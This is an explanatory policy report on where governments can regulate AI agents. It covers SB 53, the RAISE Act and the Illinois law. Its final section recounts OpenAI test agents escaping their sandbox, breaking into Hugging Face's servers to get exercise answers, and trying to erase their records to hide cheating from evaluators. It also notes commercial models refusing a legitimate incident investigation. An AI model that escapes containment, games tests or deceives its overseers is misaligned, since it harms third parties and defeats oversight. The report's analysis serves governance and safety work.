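# Where governments can intervene in the development, deployment and use of AI agents

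## The stages of an AI agent's life and who controls each

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, with little human direction, by using tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a payment account. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot could only describe. Several parties usually share control over what an agent does. One company trains the underlying AI model, the same company or another turns it into a product, a business deploys the product, websites and payment firms interact with the agent, and a user gives it tasks.

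Governments can make rules for any of these parties. US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The press calls them all "AI legislation", but they deal with different harms and bind different companies and people.

### What makes a system an agent

Nobody has settled on a test for when software becomes an agent. In May 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI agents, and Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, reported the results. They drew no dividing line. On their account a system is more or less agentic, depending on four characteristics:

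- Goal complexity: the system pursues long-term or varied goals, where a less agentic one carries out single, closely defined tasks.
- Environment complexity: it works in open-ended settings, in which many things can happen next and few of them are easy to predict.
- Independent planning and adaptation: it makes its own plan and revises it, where a less agentic system follows fixed instructions.
- Direct action: it acts on its surroundings itself, where a less agentic system gives a person information to act on.

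A chatbot that advises a human hacker scores low on direct action. A system that plans and carries out a real break-in on one high-level instruction scores high on all four, and a system that wins a staged hacking contest falls in between. Direct action has the most obvious legal consequences, because an agent that buys a television deals with a shop or a bank, which a chatbot that only recommends one never does.

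AI agents performed poorly in 2024. At the workshop, participants asked one to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, D.C., and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Toner and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the number of steps in a task, since each step is another chance to go wrong. For example, if an agent got each step right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete twenty steps in a row only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

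AI agents are now ordinary products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used ones. Programming agents write code with minimal oversight, and general assistants send email, book travel and shop. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Shopping agents still make many mistakes. When the card network Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Sales through agents are still small. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, against $40 billion in payments of all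 kinds a year earlier, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). But these sales are growing fast from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter, shows 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Stripe and Forter each count only the sales that pass through their own networks.

### One purchase, from training to payment

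Muse is a useful example because Meta has described in some detail how it works. Suppose a shopper asks Muse for a television for console games, and it picks an unsuitable one. Wahba reports a similar failure in Visa's test, where many agents did not ask whether the television had to be game-compatible.

The model developer, the company that trains the underlying AI model, comes first. In this example, the developer is Meta and the model is Muse Spark. A developer sees its training data and the results of its own tests. It can change the model itself, for example by training it to ask what a television is for before choosing one, and the change affects every agent that runs on the model. But the developer cannot control the model's behaviour precisely, because a model consists of an enormous number of learned parameters, with no hand-written rule about televisions that an engineer could correct.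 Toner and colleagues judged in 2024 that work on the model could reduce bad behaviour without ruling it out. A developer also cannot know in advance which shops the model will visit, whose money it will use, or for what purpose. In its launch post, Meta (2026) describes Muse Spark as "built for real-world agentic work" but does not explain how it trained and tested the model.

The next stage is controlled by the agent builder, the company that combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions. It exercises control mainly through scaffolding, the software that feeds prompts to the model and converts the model's output into clicks, searches and messages. The builder can watch every step in testing and set limits outside the model. Meta says that in its product Muse, a second agent called the Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the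 internet. It also says that passwords and card details are stored separately, so that Muse can use them without reading them. If the Sentinel is itself an AI system, it could also make mistakes, and Toner and colleagues warned that monitoring AI with AI makes the whole system harder to inspect. The builder also cannot foresee what a web page will contain or what a shopper has left unsaid. It could have the agent ask a question about games consoles, but it could not add a question for every product on sale.

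The deployer is the business or public body that puts an agent to work under its own authority. For Muse this is Meta again, but a travel company that rented an agent from someone else would also be a deployer, even if it had no part in training it. A deployer decides who may use the agent, in which countries and within what limits, and it can switch the agent off. It can also see real use, which no developer's test fully reproduces. How much it sees depends partly on the agent's design. Muse runs on a virtual machine (an isolated computer that exists only as software) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta lets users opt out of having their interactions train its models, and it plans a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. With that version, Meta would presumably learn of the wrong television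 only if the shopper complained. CSET's participants had anticipated this conflict between monitoring and privacy, since the records that show what an agent did also reveal details of somebody's private life.

The agent then reaches a shop's website. The shop is a third-party platform, meaning a website, marketplace, bank or card network that the agent deals with but that did not build or deploy it. The shop sees the order and the delivery address, and can compare them with thousands of others, but it does not see the conversation in which the shopper mentioned games. It can describe its televisions better, refuse a sale, or block the agent. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocked Muse from its site, as Albu reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026). A shop must recognise agents before it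 can treat them differently. *Mapping AI Policy* lists as a weakness of regulating platforms that they often cannot tell an agent from a person unless the agent carries some identifier. In the week of Black Friday, only 20% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through a commerce protocol, a standard channel for agents' purchases, and the count would exclude any agent orders that Forter mistook for a human's.

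Payment runs through another third-party platform. Muse can pay with Stripe's wallet, Link, which hides the shopper's real card by generating a single-use card number. A payment firm sees the seller and the amount, but it can't tell from those whether the agent bought the right television. It can decline the charge or cap the agent's spending, as OpenAI's new Wallet does with limits that the customer sets.

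The last actor is the end user, the person who gives the agent tasks or for whom it acts. Only the shopper knows from the start what the television is for. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs a separate approval, even from a shopper who has already connected the store and saved a payment method. Users can also withdraw the agent's access to a service and read a log of what it has done and plans to do. They cannot easily know which televisions the agent passed over or why the model chose this one. To catch the mistake on the approval screen, the shopper would have to understand the specifications, which may be what they wanted help with.

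### The seven-stage map

Curl and Rozenshtein extend this chain back to the hardware, giving it seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms, and end users. The cases in the following sections start at the fourth stage, model developers. A handful of firms make the chips and rent out the computing power, so governments can restrict or monitor access at those points, as the United States does with export controls on advanced chips. Such rules are blunt because shopping agents and medical research projects run on the same hardware.

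The map's fifth stage, the application deployer, covers both the company that builds an agent and the business that deploys it. It helps to separate the two for agents because a business that buys a finished agent controls much less of it than the builder does. The map also counts a bank or hospital that uses AI in its own work as an end user, alongside private individuals, but in the cases that follow such an organisation is a deployer.

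| Role | Stage on the map | In the television purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 4 | Meta |
| Agent builder | 5 | Meta |
| Deployer | 5, or 7 for an organisation that uses AI in its own work | Meta |
| Third-party platform | 6 | The shop, Shopify, Stripe |
| End user | 7 | The shopper |

Meta fills three of the five roles, and large firms commonly fill more than one. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which is a cloud provider through Google Cloud, a data supplier through YouTube, a model developer through Google DeepMind and a deployer through its Gemini app. They conclude that lawmakers should regulate each role in the chain from building an AI system to the harm it causes, regardless of which company fills it.

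Assigning duties by type of firm rather than by role produces odd results. If every firm that sells agents had to test its model before release, a five-person start-up that rents its model would have to test a training process it never saw. If the duty fell only on firms that do nothing except train models, Meta could escape it by also selling an agent. A duty on anyone who develops a model would cover Meta but not the start-up. The start-up would still have to meet the requirements for agent builders, and Meta, as both model developer and agent builder, would have to meet both sets of requirements.

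The split of roles also affects who learns about an agent's problems. Meta's staff who handle complaints about Muse can pass them to colleagues who train the next model. When separate companies do these jobs, complaints reach the model's developer only if someone has a reason to send them. In 2024, Toner and colleagues could not tell whether a few companies would develop and sell their agents entirely in-house, a second tier of firms would build agents on rented models, or people would use freely available agents. They expected each outcome to spread responsibility differently.

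### Early and late, upstream and downstream

Governments can intervene early (*ex ante*), before harm occurs, through testing, disclosure or limits on release. They can also intervene late (*ex post*), after harm occurs, through lawsuits, fines or recalls. The two overlap somewhat, because a company that expects to pay damages for harm has a reason to prevent it, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out.

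Rules can also apply upstream, nearer to the model's development, or downstream, nearer to its use. Curl and Rozenshtein draw a fixed line between upstream and downstream, with data suppliers on one side and model developers on the other. For cases that begin with the developer, it is more useful to treat the terms as relative. An agent builder, for example, is downstream of the model developer and upstream of the shopper.

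The timing of an intervention is separate from whether it applies upstream or downstream. A law requiring every agent to ask its user before making a payment would act early but far downstream, while a lawsuit against the company that trained the model would come late but reach upstream. Which combination suits a given harm depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm.

### The least-cost avoider

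When several parties could have prevented a harm, the law has to decide which of them pays. One principle in tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, is that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. This gives the party best placed to prevent the harm a reason to do so. For example, a shop might be able to prevent a certain mistake for $1 per sale, while a customer would need $20 worth of time to do the same. If the shop is liable, it will spend the dollar as long as the mistakes would otherwise cost it more than $1 per sale on average, and customers won't have to spend the $20.

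The least-cost avoider can be hard to identify. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medical claims, the deployer could have added safeguards or a warning, the platform that distributed the text could have labelled or filtered it, and the user could have checked it.

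These precautions are hard to compare. Extra caution in training affects every product that uses the model, including those in which a doctor wants a direct answer. A warning is easy to add, but people may ignore it. A platform would have to judge whether medical claims are true across a huge volume of text, and *Mapping AI Policy* doubts that platforms can do this reliably. Checking the answer might take the user ten minutes, but people who are able to assess it often wouldn't have needed to ask.

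Who can prevent a harm most cheaply also depends on the facts of the case. If one model gives the same wrong dose in a hundred products, a single correction by the developer is probably cheaper than a hundred by deployers. If the error occurs at one clinic because it connected its assistant to an outdated list of drugs, the clinic could have found the error, but the developer hardly could. The answer is not always clear. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who wrote in 2024 that when medical AI causes harm, neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in the position of cheapest avoider. People also disagree about who *ought* to have prevented the harm, and comparing costs does not settle that question.

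Curl and Rozenshtein nonetheless draw some rough starting points from the principle. For deliberate misuse, they would hold the user who chose it responsible. For material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse, they suggest joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full sum from any one responsible party. For unpredictable failures, such as made-up facts in a model's output, they would hold developers and deployers responsible, because they are best placed to build safeguards around the model. The false medical advice is a failure of this sort, so this starting point assigns responsibility to the developer and the deployer rather than the platform or the user. Price and Cohen found no clear answer between those two.

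## State laws that act on developers before release

The first US laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, and the state can penalise the developer for breaking it. The developer does not need permission to release a model. The quality of the plan is largely up to the developer, since the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

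California's legislators passed SB 53 while the evidence about the risks was still thin. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use.

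### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Reaching that threshold would take nine or ten months on 10,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. The heavier duties apply only to a large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

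SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. An agent could do the last of these, but stealing $10 million from bank accounts would cause only a hundredth of the damage required, and a mistaken purchase would cause far less.

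A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, which is relevant to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. It can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

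A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

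The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of the incidents listed in the statute involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if no harm has occurred, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

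The law also protects employees who report problems, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees who discover the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

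SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to publish the required report at release faces no fine under SB 53.

### How New York and Illinois differ

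New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53 word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so. A company that discovered an incident on 1 March would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

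New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must help pay for the office. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety, so it works as a register rather than a licence. The office can write further reporting rules, a broader power than SB 53 gives any agency. New York's act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower chapter.

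Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the three laws. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

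The federal government may displace all three laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review, but displacing a state statute takes Congress or a court. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. Because the draft targets model development, it would threaten these three laws more than state rules for businesses that use agents.

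### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI was publicly accused of breaking it. In early February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough at coding to make serious cyberattacks easier.

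Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at this level of cyber risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53 even if nobody gets hurt.

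OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

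Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. When Nolan's article appeared on 10 February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

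OpenAI had good control over the risk in this case because it had both trained the model and built the agent. The dispute is about what it had promised. Under SB 53, a company must follow a framework that it writes itself, so a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. OpenAI could also have changed its framework before the release and published its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

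A law that required approval before release would have forced OpenAI and a regulator to agree first on what the framework meant. That might have delayed a useful product over a danger that had not materialised. SB 53 leaves that question until customers already have the model, and a fine of $1 million would do little to reduce the risk from a model in wide use.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new, stronger safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state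 would then write the wording that OpenAI and the Midas Project argued over. Companies could still dispute its meaning but would no longer benefit from having written it vaguely.

### Models below the compute threshold

All of this applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan's count apparently includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed this on Twitter. SB 53 also counts this later training, so these models would still fall below its threshold.

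Anthropic is still covered if it has trained one model above the threshold. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model, and the status does not expire. Kaplan's "most" suggests that some Claude models exceeded the threshold. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that these include the Mythos and Fable models, but Anthropic has not published a list. Anthropic's revenue is well over $500 million, so it would then be a large frontier developer.

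The smaller models are another matter, because nearly every duty in the statute refers to frontier models. For a large frontier developer, the text works out as follows:

| Duty under SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations | The same company's other general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Not required |
| Report at release | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Required within 15 days | Encouraged |
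| Summaries of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Applies | Applies |

Whistleblower protection is the exception because the whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a term with no compute threshold. A safety researcher at Anthropic could therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the smaller Claude models and still be protected, but a researcher at a company that had never trained a model above the law's compute threshold would not be.

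A developer can choose to do more than the law requires, for example by promising in its published framework to assess all its models. SB 53 is unclear on whether breaking that promise for a smaller model would be a violation. It penalises a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but it also describes the framework as a document about frontier models.

A model produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, could also stay under the threshold while retaining much of the larger model's ability. The statute counts the operations used to train a model and to modify an earlier one, but it does not mention those that went into a larger model whose outputs served as training data.

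Legislators still had reasons to use compute. A company can estimate the number of operations before it begins training, but it has to test a model to learn what it can do. A compute threshold also exempts most small companies, since few can afford such a large training run. The EU AI Act also uses a compute threshold, set lower at 10^25 operations, for its strictest rules on models.

But outsiders often cannot check the number. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the threshold, according to Our World in Data. Epoch's database has no figure for about half of its notable models, and many of those are the newest leading models.

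Kaplan's post is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so it would miss much of what makes a model useful as an agent.

California cannot adjust the threshold quickly. An early version of SB 53 covered some models below the threshold and let the Attorney General change who counted as a developer. Legislators dropped both provisions, again to satisfy opponents. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the Legislature, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department took public comments until June 2026,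 six months before Kaplan's post.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Before SB 53 passed, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different solution. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that the law should target companies rather than models. The rules would cover a company based on a characteristic of the whole company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would then apply to how it runs its business, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

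They argue in part that training compute is becoming a poor guide to ability. A model can now do better by using more computing power when it answers a question, which doesn't count as training. Better methods also produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Kaplan's disclosure a year and a half later supports this point. A spending test would have covered Anthropic and all its Claude models without anyone having to count each model's operations.

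They also argue that many of the dangers do not come from any single finished model. Someone might steal a company's research secrets, an employee might sabotage its safeguards, or the company might let AI run too much of its research. A rule that takes effect only when a model is released comes too late to prevent these. Governments already supervise banks as institutions, rather than approving each loan, because a bank's overall conduct can be dangerous even if each transaction looks sound.

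A small company might build something dangerous while spending too little to meet the threshold. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling, a company that spends far less than $1 billion will eventually be able to match today's best models. A compute threshold has the same problem. Lowering the spending threshold would cover more of these companies, but it would also burden start-ups that pose little risk. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation.

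Rules based on a company's AI spending could also cover too many companies. A large retailer might spend heavily on AI that only forecasts demand for shoes, so the law would still need to identify companies that work on powerful general-purpose models. That would again require a test of the model, though perhaps a looser one. A company might also split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, unless the law adds their spending together, as SB 53 does with revenue.

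SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It uses compute to decide which developers and models it covers, and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and still avoid the duty to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. The strongest arrangement may be a spending test for companies plus a narrower model test for powerful systems from smaller developers, although regulators would have to keep two thresholds up to date.

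The RAISE Act and SB 53 do little about companies that build agents on other developers' models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on such models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. SB 53's definition also excludes them. It even excludes a builder that fine-tunes a downloaded model, unless the builder itself uses, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

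### What agent makers disclose

Without a legal duty, most companies publish little about the safety of their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. They included 12 chat assistants with agentic tools, 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. The Index found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some of these companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but a customer or regulator who relied on public documents could not have known.

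The Index rated 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models.

A safety report on the underlying model can only partly substitute for one on the agent. It can show that the model refuses to write malicious code, but not whether a particular builder gave the agent access to a customer's email or made it ask before spending money. SB 53 requires reports only on models' catastrophic risks. A builder that rents its model from another company could publish nothing about how it tested its agent and still comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

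## The Hugging Face incident and rules for internal testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them.

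According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets.

Rules that take effect when a product reaches customers are hard to apply to this incident. No business had deployed these agents, and no end user had given them a task. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it never intended to release the prototype, so the report that California's SB 53 requires at release would never have been due.

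### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, whose staff investigate but let the test continue |
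| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
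| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network prompts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face therefore found the intrusion before OpenAI, the company that caused it. OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had published its account three days earlier. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It linked its agents to the intrusion when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

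OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. The people who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May, or did not understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

### Who could have prevented it

OpenAI looks like the least-cost avoider. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and it used this software on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the software after studying the incident, so this estimate benefits from hindsight.

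OpenAI could also have changed the test. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Removing them, or rewarding an agent for giving up, might have taken away much of the motive to look for answers elsewhere. Turning the normal safeguards back on would have helped too. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its commercial ChatGPT product could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a test with the safeguards on doesn't show what a model could do if someone removed them, which OpenAI needs to know.

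Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws that the agents exploited, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. But Hugging Face did not know about all of the flaws, and it had no way of knowing that another company was running a test.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had warned in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists. The model could be stolen, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. METR therefore wanted developers to test earlier and to disclose more about the models they use internally.

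The Hugging Face incident supports METR's main claim but complicates the remedy, because the danger came from the test itself. If a law only required more tests of hacking ability, companies would more often run capable models with the safeguards off. The law would also need to set standards for containing the tests, like the containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

### The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face

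The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for its tests were still on for customers, and safeguards of this kind hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, from providers it did not name. The providers' safety systems blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the systems could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

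Hugging Face turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This worked, and it kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The software developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts the people who secure software. Hugging Face itself recommended that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

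A refusal built into a model or its service applies to every customer, including the minority with a good reason to ask. One solution is to verify defenders and give them fewer restrictions. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and added Hugging Face after the incident. The programme only helps companies that join before an attack, and a small company may not think to apply.

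### Which legal duties applied

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025) describes these as incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in killed nobody, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines. If the break-in counts as a serious incident, it is probably because it damaged property or, if the agents reached personal data, because it violated the right to data protection.

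Causation would be easier to show. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) treats a malfunction as a cause, even an indirect one, if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Hugging Face would not have suffered this intrusion if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

The greater obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. This argument is strong for the prototype but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

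The law firm HSF Kramer advises in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) that organisations must report a breach of personal data under UK and EU law even when no human attacker was involved. The organisation responsible for the data has to report the breach, normally within 72 hours. In this case that would be Hugging Face, which would have had to explain the cause to the regulator despite knowing the least about it.

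In the United States, California's SB 53 was already in force. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months, which makes the summaries a poor way to learn of an attack that lasts a few days.

SB 53's 15-day duty to report incidents is faster but has a high bar. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the only clause that could apply is the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it did, and the compute threshold and other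 conditions were met, a report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. These reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. Similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect.

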